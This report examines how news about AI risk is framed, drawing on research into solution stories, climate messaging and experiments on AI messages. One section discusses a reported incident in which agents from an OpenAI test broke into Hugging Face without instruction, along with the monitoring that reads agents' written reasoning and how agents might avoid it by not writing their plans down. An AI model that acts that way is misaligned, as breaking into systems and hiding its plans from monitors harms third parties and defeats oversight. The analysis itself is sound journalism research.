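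*The Paradox of Negative News* reports an experiment that may explain why people's clicks differ from their stated preferences. Researchers showed people real news in an imitation social media feed and tracked what they did. Negative items had the advantage at first but lost it after a few seconds, while interest in positive items declined more slowly. Upworthy's headline tests captured only that first moment. Editors will therefore overestimate how much people want bad news if they look only at clicks, and underestimate how reliably it catches their attention if they look only at surveys.

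Editors who run solution stories probably won't lose many clicks. In Overgaard's other 2021 experiment, on social media updates about COVID-19, people were equally motivated to click constructive and conventional headlines, according to the Constructive Institute. The experiment may have missed a small difference, though. One negative word raised Upworthy's click rate by 2.3 percent, which is far too small a difference for an ordinary survey experiment to detect.

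The evidence on whether solution stories bring back people who avoid the news is poor. One reason for optimism is that 39 percent of news avoiders told YouGov that the news harms their mood, and these stories reliably improve mood. Baden and colleagues also mention that traffic to *The Huffington Post*'s good news section grew by 85 percent in a year, but most of that growth could have come from people who were already reading the site.

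Experiments also don't show whether solution-focused stories would attract people who avoid the news, because researchers ask or pay participants to read the article, and the *Deseret News* tested readers who had already come to its homepage. In a two-week experiment, McIntyre gave people constructive news through Google's voice assistant. According to the Constructive Institute, their mood improved and they became more critical of the negativity of ordinary news, but they did not engage more with the news. Selective avoiders who come to like solution-focused stories may therefore find other news even harder to bear.

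A fair test would recruit people who say they avoid the news, send half of them a weekly solution story and the other half an ordinary story for several months, and count how often each group opened anything else.

### What a solution story about AI needs

Experiments on solution stories have mostly covered subjects such as poverty, illness and the environment, so applying their results to AI is an inference. The Hugging Face break-in can still serve as an example of what a full solution story would need, which is much more than the solution opening in the first section.

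The Center for Media Engagement's 2014 report lists ten questions that a solutions story should try to answer, including whether it explains causes, gives how-to details and draws on people with direct experience. The table uses six of them.

| Question | What the public record offers | What the reporter still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| What caused the problem? | OpenAI was not using its monitoring software on the test where the attack began | Who decided that, and why |
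| How does the response work? | Software scans the agents' written reasoning and alerts security staff | What triggers an alert, who reads it on a Sunday night, and whether that person may stop a test |
| What is the evidence? | OpenAI estimates that its current system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach | How the system performs against attacks its engineers have never seen, in a trial run by outsiders |
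| What are the limits? | Some staff noticed odd behavior in May and nobody followed it up in time | How many alerts are false, and what happens when agents do not write their plans down |
| What can others learn? | A laboratory may watch its products closely and its experiments hardly at all | Whether any other laboratory has closed the same gap, and at what cost |
| Who has ground-level knowledge? | OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR have all published accounts | What the people who answer the alerts think of them |

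The question about false alerts deserves the most space because the safeguard's usefulness depends on the answer, which a company is least likely to volunteer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory runs 100,000 agent sessions a month and 10 of them go wrong. If its software catches 9 of those 10 but also flags 1 percent of the harmless sessions, it will produce about 1,000 false alerts, and staff will have to check about 112 alerts for each real one. After a month of this they may stop looking carefully. OpenAI's estimate concerns a single attack that had already happened, so it cannot show how often the software would have raised false alerts.

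An honest paragraph on the limits might read as follows. It is the author's own, like the three openings.

> The software can warn people, but it cannot make them act. Staff at OpenAI saw signs of trouble in May, two months before the break-in, but their warning led to no action. The software also reads only what the agents write, so it might miss a plan that an agent pursued without describing it. OpenAI's estimate that the software would have caught July's attack is based on records of that attack, and the next one may look different.

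This paragraph makes the story less comforting but more useful. It shows a security manager elsewhere what to fix besides the software, and it gives a voter reason to ask candidates whether such systems should have to undergo outside testing. The article should also mention critics' alternatives, such as keeping dangerous tests off any network or not running them at all, so that it doesn't read as a campaign for monitoring.

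Stories about other responses to AI risk need the same discipline. A story about incident reporting should describe a case in which one company's report led another to fix the same fault, or say that the reporter found none. A story about audits should say who paid the auditors, whether they found anything the company had missed or been unwilling to disclose, and what happened afterwards. An article that only announces a new audit rule may be important news, but it contains no evidence that the rule works.

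## What did climate coverage show about fear and hope?

Climate change is the closest precedent for news about AI risk. It is a global danger that no reader can remove alone, and journalists, scientists and campaigners have argued for years about whether to frighten people or encourage them. Researchers have now tested climate messages on more than 100,000 people. In the largest test, a gloomy message made people more willing to share information but did not make them work harder for the cause. Hopeful messages have had mixed results, and most messages change beliefs and policy support by only a few points. The coverage also had two failings that tests of single messages could not detect. American newspapers often gave doubters as much room as scientists, and politicians became the public face of the issue.

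### The early case against fear

*Fear Won't Do It* (O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole, 2009) reports two studies of how people respond to pictures of climate change and to icons, such as polar bears, that stand for the whole problem. Frightening images could attract attention, but fear was generally a poor way to get people personally involved. Much larger tests later found a similar gap between attracting attention and prompting action.

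Feinberg and Willer (2011), in *Apocalypse Soon?*, made the stronger claim that dire warnings can make people doubt that the climate is warming at all. Many people deeply believe that the world is just, orderly and stable. News that a catastrophe will strike children who did nothing to cause it threatens this belief, and the easiest way to keep it is to decide that the news is wrong.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* describes the study's first experiment, which measured how strongly 97 students at the University of California, Berkeley, believed in a just world. Half the students then read a news article about global warming that ended with apocalyptic consequences, and half read a version that ended with possible solutions, such as technology to cut emissions. Those who read the hopeful ending were more open to believing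 in global warming and had more faith in science, according to the association's *Global warming warnings can backfire*. The frightening ending raised skepticism only among students who believed strongly in a just world.

The second experiment is better known but weaker. *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* (Kaplan) describes how 45 adults unscrambled sentences suggesting either that justice always prevails or that it often does not. All of them then watched two campaign videos, one showing a train speeding towards a small girl and the other showing anxious children imitating a ticking clock. Participants whose sentences had suggested a just world were 29 percent more skeptical than the others and 21 percent less willing to reduce their carbon footprint. But everyone saw the same frightening videos, so the experiment varied belief in a just world, not the amount of fear. With about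 22 people in each group, a few unusual participants could also have produced much of the difference.

Feinberg and Willer's case against dire messages rested on data from 142 people. Both researchers later worked on a replication, *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (2021), which describes psychologists as divided over whether such messages raise or lower belief. Willer also helped run a broader check, led by Jan Voelkel of Cornell University. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (2026) includes five replication studies, with 3,216 people, that tested three highly cited messaging strategies and found limited evidence that any of them persuades people. An editor who drops a grim AI story for fear that it will make readers deny the risk is relying on an idea that may be true of some readers but has little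 evidence behind it.

The charity that made the videos defended them differently. Its communications director told Kaplan that strong messages have a place in activating people who already agree with the sender, and that one of its current advertisements was aimed at Congress. On this view, whether a message works depends on who receives it and what the sender wants them to do.

### Eleven messages in 63 countries

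Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested this directly by comparing the effects of 11 messages on several outcomes. They chose the messages from 36 proposals they had requested from researchers around the world. Between July 2022 and July 2023, 83,927 people completed the survey. The analysis includes the 59,440, from 63 countries, who passed two attention checks and a practice task. Each person was randomly assigned one of the messages or, for comparison, a passage from Charles Dickens's *Great Expectations*, with about 5,000 people in each group.

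Three of the messages roughly match the frames in this report:

- The gloomy message, close to a catastrophic frame, said that climate change was happening faster than scientists had thought and that readers had barely begun to imagine the "terrors" possible within a young adult's lifetime. It came with matching pictures. The researchers' own article in Scientific American calls David Wallace-Wells's book *The Uninhabitable Earth* the archetype of such writing.
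- The local message, close to a present-harm frame, described two recent disasters in the reader's own region. Americans read about the 2021 heat wave and hurricanes Harvey and Irma. People then wrote about how climate change would affect their family and community.
- The success message, the nearest to a solution frame, described collective action that had worked, such as the international effort to restore the ozone layer and protests in the American Midwest that led five governors to plan a charging network for electric cars. Unlike a true solution frame, it did not dwell on what had failed.

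Several of the other messages were exercises that newspapers could not run. In one, people wrote a letter to a child, to be read in 2055, explaining what they had done to protect the planet.

| Outcome | How the researchers measured it | Most effective message | Gain over the Dickens group | Effect of the gloomy message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Agreement with four statements, from 0 to 100 | Local disasters | 2.3 points | Less than the local message |
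| Policy support | Agreement with nine policies, from 0 to 100 | Letter to a future reader | 2.6 points | Less than the letter, and a loss among doubters |
| Sharing | Willingness to post a climate tip on social media | Gloomy message | 12.1 percent | The largest gain of all |
| Effort | Pages of a tedious task completed to plant trees, from 0 to 8 | None | None | Fewer trees |

The gloomy message had by far its largest effect on sharing. Unlike Watson and colleagues' comparison of different articles, this test randomly assigned people to read the gloomy text, so the text itself made them more willing to share. But they agreed to share a practical tip, that giving up meat and dairy for two meals a day could cut food-related emissions by 60 percent. The result suggests that frightened people want to pass on something useful, but it does not show whether they would pass on the frightening text.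 The test also measured only whether people said they would share, which takes a few seconds.

The tree-planting task measured effort. People searched pages of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit, and for each page they completed, the researchers paid for a real tree, up to eight per person. Together they earned 333,333 trees. No message made people do more than the Dickens group did, and the gloomy message, the local message, the letter and an appeal to work together appeared to make them do less.

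Time, rather than fear, may explain why some messages reduced planting. Those messages took the longest to get through, and people who take online surveys have limited time. When the researchers adjusted for that time, five other messages raised planting slightly, although some of the reductions remained. Another explanation is that people who have just read about an overwhelming catastrophe see no point in planting one tree. This would resemble the fear control that Witte's model predicts, but the experiment can't separate the two explanations. About half of all participants also completed all eight pages and could do no more, which made any benefit harder to detect. The safest reading is that gloomy messages did not make people work harder, and the evidence that they made people give up is weak.

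The effects also varied with how strongly people believed in climate change beforehand, which the averages don't show. Average belief was already very high, at 85.7 on the 100-point scale, and average policy support was 72.2. The researchers estimated that the gloomy message lowered support for climate policy among people whose belief was below about 65 before the experiment. This is some evidence for the worry behind Feinberg and Willer's work, though it concerns policy support rather than belief. The same message raised willingness to share even among skeptics. The success message's effects were more useful for journalists. It raised belief even among people who started with little, and it raised policy support among people with moderate to high belief, but hardly at all among firm skeptics.

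In a linked study, behavioral scientists and members of the public predicted how the messages would affect Americans. The scientists were better than the public at predicting changes in belief and policy support, but neither group accurately predicted the effect on tree planting. Newsrooms that guess whether fear or hope makes readers act are unlikely to do better.

### Newer tests and the limits of a single message

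In the 2026 paper, Voelkel's team tested the ten most cited climate messages in the research literature on 13,544 Americans. A journal had accepted the plan in August 2023, before the results were known, which made it hard to leave disappointing results unpublished. Six messages changed more than one attitude, by 1 to 4 percentage points. *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides* (Reinhart and Pobis, 2026) reports that messages about the scientific consensus did the most to strengthen the belief that the world has warmed. Democrats and Republicans responded in much the same way. No message made people more likely to say they would donate to environmental organizations.

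Voelkel told Reinhart and Pobis that such messages are less like surgery than like a session of physical therapy that shows what would have to change for a lasting improvement. News readers encounter an issue hundreds of times, while the experiments show participants one message once. Repetition could add small effects together, or it could just as well make people tired of the subject, and a one-session experiment can't show which.

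*A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 ways to encourage public, political and financial advocacy among 31,324 US residents, including an exercise in which people wrote about protecting the environment for patriotic reasons. Advocacy is closer than planting trees to what campaigners for AI rules want from readers. A 2026 headline in The Stanford Daily was *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds*. That finding is consistent with the results for the success message in the 63-country test and with smaller climate experiments in which messages about collective efficacy raised people's intention to act together.

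Fear can still be useful. Gradidge, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Fear motivates and dread stalls*, asked 418 people in the United Kingdom about ten current emotions. Support for climate policy was higher among people who felt more fear and lower among those who felt more dread. None of the ten emotions, including hope, was related to belief in climate change or to climate action. Participants weren't shown frightening messages, so the study can't establish that fear causes support, and people may not clearly distinguish fear from dread. Still, the results are a reason not to treat all unpleasant feelings as equally harmful.

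### When good news weakens motivation

In 2014 the world's carbon emissions stopped growing for the first time in 40 years. *A cautionary note about messages of hope* (Hornsey and Fielding, 2016) tested how people respond to this kind of news. Optimistic messages about emissions made climate change seem less risky, which made people less distressed, and less distressed people were less motivated to help. Distress was strongly correlated with motivation, but hope was not.

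Someone who learns that a problem is shrinking has good reason to worry less about it and spend their effort elsewhere. But a year of flat emissions doesn't mean climate change is solved, because carbon dioxide keeps building up in the atmosphere as long as people emit it faster than nature absorbs it.

*Climate change appeals may be more effective when they're pessimistic* (Reynolds, 2020) reports a study in which appeals with pessimistic endings seemed to engage people more than appeals with optimistic ones. Feinberg and Willer found the opposite with their two article endings, and neither result is strong enough to settle which kind of ending works better.

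Hornsey and Fielding's result gives more reason for caution about progress news than about solution stories. Suppose break-ins by AI agents fell by half next year. A story that reported only the fall would be like the emissions headline, and readers could reasonably relax. A solution story would also have to report which attacks still succeeded.

### New reasons for the same policy

Some campaigners hoped to avoid the choice between fear and hope by giving other reasons for climate policy. People unmoved by rising seas might support the same measures for the sake of jobs or clean air. Bernauer and McGrath (2016), in *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, tested this in two experiments with 1,664 Americans in total. Participants read a text that justified climate policy by its effect on climate risks, the economy, community life or health. The experiments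 then measured support for government policy, intentions to change personal behavior, and willingness to be an active citizen on environmental issues.

On average, the reasons had very small effects that could have been due to chance. The alternative reasons did no better among climate skeptics, the people they were supposed to win over. Where the effects on skeptics looked larger, they were negative, though these could also have been due to chance. People were more willing to support government action than to act themselves, and a considerable share of those who did not think climate change was serious still backed government measures.

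Later research gives more support to one of the alternatives, health. *Communicating the health implications of global environmental change* (2026) reviews experiments on messages about health. In four of the five that compared a health message with an unrelated message or none, the health message increased support for climate policy. In another study, 7,500 adults chose between pairs of messages, and the health versions did better than versions about the environment, the economy or migration. Some of the disagreement comes from what the studies compared. Bernauer and McGrath compared one reason for climate policy with another, whereas four of the studies that favored health compared a reason with no reason. A message about an issue can shift people's views even when the choice of angle adds little.

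Bernauer and McGrath's explanation for their result matters more for AI than the result itself. They argue that by the time people join an experiment, they have already heard years of competing claims about climate change, and their party loyalties and friends also shape what they think, so reading one more paragraph has too little influence to change their views. They thought it might still influence people who know little about the subject or have weak or mixed opinions.

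### How people follow climate news

The Reuters Institute has surveyed people about climate news in Brazil, France, Germany, India, Japan, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States since 2022. The surveys are online, and the respondents in India and Pakistan are far better educated than those countries' populations.

Many people who avoid climate news apparently avoid all news. In the Reuters Institute's *How we follow climate change*, the share who actively avoid climate news ranged from 10 percent in Japan to 41 percent in India, and in seven of the eight countries it was within 5 points of the share who avoid news in general. If AI is similar, a survey on avoidance of AI news would mostly find people who avoid all news, and a rise in AI news avoidance would mean little unless it outpaced the rise in general news avoidance.

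People who avoid climate news gave four main reasons at similar rates: 27 percent found it untrustworthy (39 percent in the United States), 27 percent said there was nothing new in it, 26 percent said it harmed their mood and 25 percent felt worn out by it. A more hopeful tone might help with mood, but not with distrust or the sense that there is nothing new. Repeated warnings from the same AI scientists could run into both of those problems.

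Across the eight countries, climate news made 63 percent of people feel concerned and 57 percent alarmed. Forty-five percent felt helpless and 42 percent motivated, so alarm does not reliably lead to either feeling. People who followed climate news every week were more likely to say it helped them know what to do, and no more likely to find it depressing. They may have learned what to do from the news, or people who already feel capable may follow it more.

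Only around 40 percent of people thought they knew at least a moderate amount about their government's main climate policies, and the figure was about the same for those who followed the news weekly and those who rarely did. Weekly readers did feel more knowledgeable about the science. These are self-ratings rather than test scores, but they suggest that years of coverage explained the danger better than it explained government decisions about it.

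The survey also found that far more people worried about climate change than considered it their country's most important issue. The share who were at least somewhat worried about its effects on people around the world ranged from 75 percent in the United States to 89 percent in India. When the institute asked for the most important issue facing their country, 13 percent in Pakistan named climate change, the highest share in any country surveyed, as did 2 percent in Brazil. In the United Kingdom, about half named the cost of living and 7 percent named climate change.

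*Climate Change News Audience Report 2025* (Ejaz, Mukherjee and Fletcher, 2025) found that 47 percent of people had seen, read or heard climate news in the past week, down from 55 percent in 2023. Since 2022 the share had fallen by 15 points in France, 11 in the United States and 7 in the United Kingdom. Interest in climate news stayed roughly level in most countries, so fatigue probably does not explain the decline. Most of the decline came from television and from people over 45, and countries where fewer people watched climate news on television saw a similar fall in climate news use overall. Ejaz and colleagues think broadcasters may be showing less climate news.

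Trust barely changed over those years. About half of people trust the news media on climate change, ranging from 36 percent in France to 72 percent in Pakistan. Seventy-one percent trust scientists, slightly more than in 2022, and 23 percent trust politicians and parties. Of the needs the institute asked about, climate news fell furthest short of what people wanted in inspiring them and giving them perspective. Still, more people thought it important that climate news keep them up to date (81 percent) and educate them (80 percent) than that it be enjoyable (74 percent).

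### False balance and party cues

Journalists are supposed to be fair to both sides of a dispute, and on climate change this rule misled readers. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as Bias*, examined 636 articles on global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. Just over half gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural variation explains it. A reader who saw one expert quoted on each side could not tell that nearly the whole field agreed with one of them.

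This is false balance, and it can occur in an article that contains no false sentences. In climate coverage, it also obscured the scientific consensus, and messages about that consensus had the strongest effect on belief in Voelkel's later test. Maxwell Boykoff later reported that false balance had largely faded from the American press by 2006, after almost two decades of heavy newspaper coverage of climate change.

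Correcting the balance did not end public disagreement. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula (2021) argue in *Party Cues in the News* that politicians who appeared in the coverage helped to divide Americans. A party cue is a signal about where a party stands, which voters use as a shortcut when they lack the time or knowledge to judge an issue themselves. Merkley and Stecula found that cues from Democratic politicians, who mostly accepted the science, were common in the news, while Republican politicians appeared less often and for years sent mixed signals. Republican voters could therefore infer their own side from the one Democrats had taken. In this account, an accurate news story in which a prominent Democrat warned about warming could still make Republicans more skeptical.

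Their evidence comes from changes in coverage and opinion over time, supported by a survey experiment, but other forces were pushing opinion in the same direction. According to *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation*, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, wrote in 2022 that economic and political interests in the United States had organized and financed misinformation. The resulting gap was large in the 2022 Reuters Institute survey, where Americans on the left were 32 points more likely than those on the right to worry about the effects of climate change, although more than half of those on the right were worried too.

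Democrats and Republicans responded alike to the same messages, which is encouraging. Voelkel's participants read short texts in a survey rather than hearing them from the politicians who usually deliver such messages. The partisan division over climate may come more from who usually speaks about the subject than from resistance to the information, though one experiment can't establish that.

### Which lessons carry over to AI

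Some of these lessons do not depend on the subject. Sharing, belief, policy support and effort responded to different messages, so a newsroom that counts shares will learn little about whether it has informed or moved anyone. A single message normally shifts responses by 1 to 4 points, so a claim that one AI article transformed opinion would need unusually good evidence. The danger of party cues should also carry over, because it depends on who speaks in a story rather than on the topic. Reporters can avoid making AI risk look like one party's issue by quoting officials from several parties. Polls taken after the September 2026 warnings show whether a party gap over extinction has begun to open.

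Other lessons depend on expert agreement, which is often much weaker on AI risk than on climate change. The 63-country test included a message that 99 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are the main cause of warming. No similar statement about extinction from AI would be true, because AI researchers disagree widely about how likely it is. Quoting both sides is therefore often accurate in AI coverage, though it was misleading in climate coverage, but this depends on the claim. It is established that agents from an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face without a human telling them to, and a story that gave equal space to someone who denied it would mislead readers in the same way. For disputed claims, readers need to know roughly how many experts hold each view, which they can't learn from two quotations.

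*Visible damage* is harder to use for AI. The local message worked by pointing to heat waves and hurricanes that people had lived through, and a flood today is a smaller version of the floods that scientists expect. AI also causes visible harm, but a scam with a cloned voice is not a smaller version of human extinction. The Hugging Face break-in comes closer because it involved systems acting in ways their makers had not intended, but readers may still reject the argument that such behavior could lead to extinction. Coverage of present harms will probably raise concern about those harms. Climate research can't show whether it also raises concern about catastrophe, which would have to be tested in experiments on AI.

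Climate change also has known remedies. Governments argue over how fast to cut emissions and who should pay, but hardly anyone in the field doubts that cutting them would help. Even the frightened participants in the 63-country test had a tip about meat and dairy to pass on. A reader frightened by a story about AI extinction has no similar tip, and proposed remedies, such as a pause in development or compulsory testing, have not been tried against that danger. The large effect of gloom on sharing may therefore be smaller for AI, or people may share the alarm itself because they have nothing else to share.

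Newspapers took almost two decades to correct false balance in climate coverage, and AI may develop too quickly to allow that much time. A safeguard that a reporter describes accurately in spring may face a much more capable model by autumn, so solution stories about AI will need updating far more often than stories about wind farms. But public opinion about AI is also newer. If Bernauer and McGrath are right that frames work best on people with weak opinions, framing could matter more for AI now than it did for climate in 2016. The 2025 climate survey hints at such weak opinions, though its question about AI was narrow. When asked whether AI would help or harm efforts to tackle climate change, 39 percent said neither or didn't know. If one article can shift these opinions, the next can shift them back.

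The last difference is the industry's position. Fossil fuel interests had reason to play down the danger, and reporters gradually learned to distrust their reassurances. Leaders of AI companies, however, issue some of the most alarming warnings. People who give warnings that could hurt their own interests are usually sincere, but an executive who calls a product dangerously powerful is also telling investors that it is powerful, and may hope for rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Reporters who suspect only the people who play down a risk, as they learned to do with climate, would miss these motives.

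Another habit from climate coverage that still applies is checking who benefits from a proposed remedy. For years, environmental agencies and charities encouraged people to calculate their personal carbon footprint. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025) reports that the oil company British Petroleum first developed and promoted such calculators. The study tested this approach against other messages and found that it did not change behavior. An AI company that urges users to check a chatbot's answers may be giving sensible advice, but this remedy leaves the company's own product unchanged.

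## What have experiments on AI messages found?

Researchers, and campaign groups looking for arguments that work, have now tested messages about AI directly. Unlike climate research, these tests can show whether stories about an AI catastrophe make people care less about the harms AI already causes, and which warnings win support for rules. In the largest experiments on extinction, alarming headlines made people slightly more inclined to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, and did not reliably lower their concern about present harms. Texts about the dangers of AI also raised support for government action by a few points. When people had to choose between messages, they found warnings about jobs and children more compelling than warnings about extinction. Nearly all of these experiments measured effects in the same sitting in which people saw the message, so nobody knows how long the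 effects last.

### The distraction dispute

In May 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Weeks later a *Nature* editorial argued against such warnings. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay responding to the editorial, quotes its claim that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Critics like these say that talk of doomsday takes attention from documented harms, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. Some add that this suits technology companies, presumably because a debate about future machines reduces scrutiny of their current products.

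Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about existential threats from AI makes people less concerned about immediate ones. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three survey experiments they ran in 2024 with 10,800 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The February experiment had 3,000 American participants, the one in May had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the one in June had 4,800 Americans.

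One group of participants saw five headlines about existential risk, each with its opening lines. Another group saw five about immediate risks, a third saw five about the benefits of AI, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups would read about different topics in writing of similar quality.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits in up to three ways. *Capability* was whether AI will or could cause the outcome, *likelihood* was the chance of it happening within ten years, and *impact* was how significant it would be if it happened. Americans in the June experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. They expected both kinds to have about the same impact. This order held in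 every group, including the people who had just read five headlines about catastrophe.

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. The table gives their effect on ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 predictions in advance. With that many tests, some results will look convincing by luck, so the last column adjusts for the number of tests.

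| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Effect of extinction headlines | Could it be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | February | +0.18 | Very unlikely |
| Capability (1 to 5) | June | +0.12 | Yes |
| Capability (1 to 10) | June | +0.14 | Yes |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | May | +0.36 | Yes |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | June | +0.07 | Yes |
| Impact (1 to 10) | May | −0.42 | Borderline |
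| Impact (1 to 10) | June | +0.11 | Yes |

If extinction headlines distracted people, most of these numbers should be negative. Six of the seven are positive, and the only statistically significant one is a gain. The one negative number, a loss of 0.42 in May, narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, and Hoes and Gilardi did not find it again in June. The June estimate and its p-value imply a range from a loss of about 0.2 points to a gain of about 0.4, so a loss as large as May's is unlikely among Americans. But half of the May participants were British and none of the June participants were, so the experiments do not rule out a small distraction effect in Britain.

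Gilardi concluded, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or.'" *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a commentary on the experiments, goes further, arguing that worrying about one AI risk usually makes people worry more about others. The February gain only weakly supports this, because the effect had shrunk by June. Hoes had summed up the paper online by contrasting current threats with "sci-fi doom". The commentary criticizes that phrase, but adds that anyone with that attitude was unlikely to have been biased towards this result.

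### What five headlines leave open

Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction hypothesis on individual readers and found little support for its strong version. Critics of extinction coverage also worry about distraction in newsrooms and parliaments, which the experiments did not study.

The control group in Zurich's experiments read nothing, so the experiments could not measure what readers lose when one story replaces another. If an editor with one free slot on the front page runs a warning about extinction instead of an investigation of biased hiring software, readers may stay just as concerned about bias in general, as the participants did, but never learn which company sold the software or what an applicant can do about it. Allaham and colleagues' counts suggest that such replacement had not happened on a large scale through 2024, since articles that mentioned societal harms outnumbered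 those that mentioned existential ones by seven to one.

Rating scales also let people give both bias and extinction high scores, whereas voters and campaigners have to choose which issues to prioritize. In earlier polling by Rethink Priorities, a research organization, 59 percent of Americans agreed with the 2023 statement on extinction and 26 percent disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 36 percent of those who disagreed said other priorities mattered more, and many of them named climate change. These people treated concern as limited. Hoes and Gilardi did ask participants to rank risks as well as rate them, which is closer to a real trade-off, but they based their conclusion about distraction on the separate ratings.

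Another gap is the effect of repeated exposure. Agenda-setting research suggests that the public's priorities follow the amount of coverage over weeks and months, and five headlines in one sitting is little exposure by comparison. A year of daily stories about AI causing extinction might crowd out other concerns, or it might keep AI in the news and help every campaign about it.

Lawmakers' time is more literally limited, because a committee that spends its morning on loss of control cannot spend it on hiring software. According to *Big bang, low bar*, extinction had come up in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament by late 2023. To find out whether those discussions displaced work on present harms, or put AI on the agenda of people who would otherwise have ignored it, researchers would need to count hearings, bills and budgets rather than survey the public.

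### Fear, hope and the demand for rules

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, by Johanna, describes an experiment for a master's dissertation at Oxford. Its 1,200 American participants each read one of three full articles or, in the control group, none. All three articles warned that future AI could cause a catastrophe, either in the hands of bad actors or by getting out of control. One focused on the dangers, one was more hopeful and stressed promising efforts to reduce the risk, and the third moved from fear to hope.

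The fearful article raised perceived risk the most. Among its readers, 9 percent called the risk extremely high, compared with 2 percent in the control group, and the share who called it extremely low was a third of the control group's. The article would have raised perceived risk further if readers had found it as credible as the others. It also increased support the most for a proposed six-month pause in some AI development.

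The articles ranked differently on support for regulation. Readers of each article were more likely than the control group to support a federal agency for AI, modeled on the one that approves drugs. Support was highest after the hopeful article, though the differences between the three could have been chance. Johanna traced the hopeful article's strength partly to its credibility and partly to readers' belief that regulation would work. Witte called this kind of belief response efficacy, and this is the only experiment on AI extinction that bears on it. The hopeful article is also the closest example in this literature of a solution frame, although it described promising efforts rather than a response with known results and limits.

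Johanna acknowledges testing too many things without firm hypotheses. Because the study used only one article for each tone, some other feature of the writing could explain the differences. The finding about fear and perceived risk is probably reliable, since the effect is large and unsurprising. The advantage of hope for regulation is more tentative and should be tested further. Lightspeed Grants helped fund the sample.

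A much bigger experiment tested messages about the economy instead of extinction. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Participants read one of three invented political statements about AI and automation, or none. Among those who read none, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement, which predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers, raised that share by 6.7 percentage points. The balanced statement raised it by 4.0 points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

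The experiment also tracked whether participants signed petitions on Change.org, a real petition site. They could choose to support an optimistic, a pessimistic or a balanced petition. The optimistic and balanced statements lowered willingness to sign any petition by about 3 points. Battiston and colleagues concluded that making AI a political issue shifts what people want from government but reduces their readiness to act on it. About 43 percent of all participants said they would sign, but only around 3 percent did. Over half of those who signed chose the balanced petition.

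Optimists changed their views most after reading the pessimistic statement and pessimists after reading the optimistic one, so the two groups ended up closer together. Battiston and colleagues suspect this is one reason parties had left AI alone, since parties look for issues that divide voters in their favor. If they are right, an alarming economic story about AI will rarely create the kind of committed following that climate or immigration has. However, the statements were three unattributed paragraphs, and a well-known politician who repeated them for a year could have a different effect.

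In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans messages about AI's effects on the environment. Negative messages raised support for regulation and lowered support for subsidies, and positive messages did the reverse. Messages about jobs, the environment and catastrophe have now all raised support for regulation. Campaigners can therefore make the case for regulation without mentioning extinction, though the rules people have in mind may differ.

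### Jobs and children against extinction

Campaign groups want to know which danger gives people the strongest reason to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

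The study used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each participant saw 15 sets of four messages drawn from the 18 and picked the most and least compelling in each set, so they saw each message about three times. This method prevents participants from rating every message highly, and their choices are used to score each message relative to the others.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by messages about children. The three messages about children also had the most similar scores, so the theme's success did not depend on a single message. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored modestly. Mental health would have ranked in the middle without one low-scoring message, in which an AI was a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real. Existential risk had the lowest score overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most population groups.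 It did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, where it came fourth of six.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that the extinction messages did worse because people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage more easily with things that resemble their own lives. All three explanations are plausible, but the message test cannot show whether they are correct. The writing may also be the cause, since only three sentences represented a whole theme.

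A low score also does not mean that a message fails. MaxDiff has no control group and scores messages only relative to each other, so it can't show whether any of them moves people to act. One of the 18 messages would come last even if they all did. Johanna's articles about catastrophe raised support for regulation compared with reading nothing, so extinction can be the weakest of six themes and still persuade.

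Trippenbach and colleagues describe their measure as the likelihood of taking action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative, but participants only chose which sentences they found more compelling. In the team's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The jobs theme won the test but may therefore be a poor one for mobilizing people. Three percent signed Battiston's petitions, which shows how far action can fall short of survey answers.

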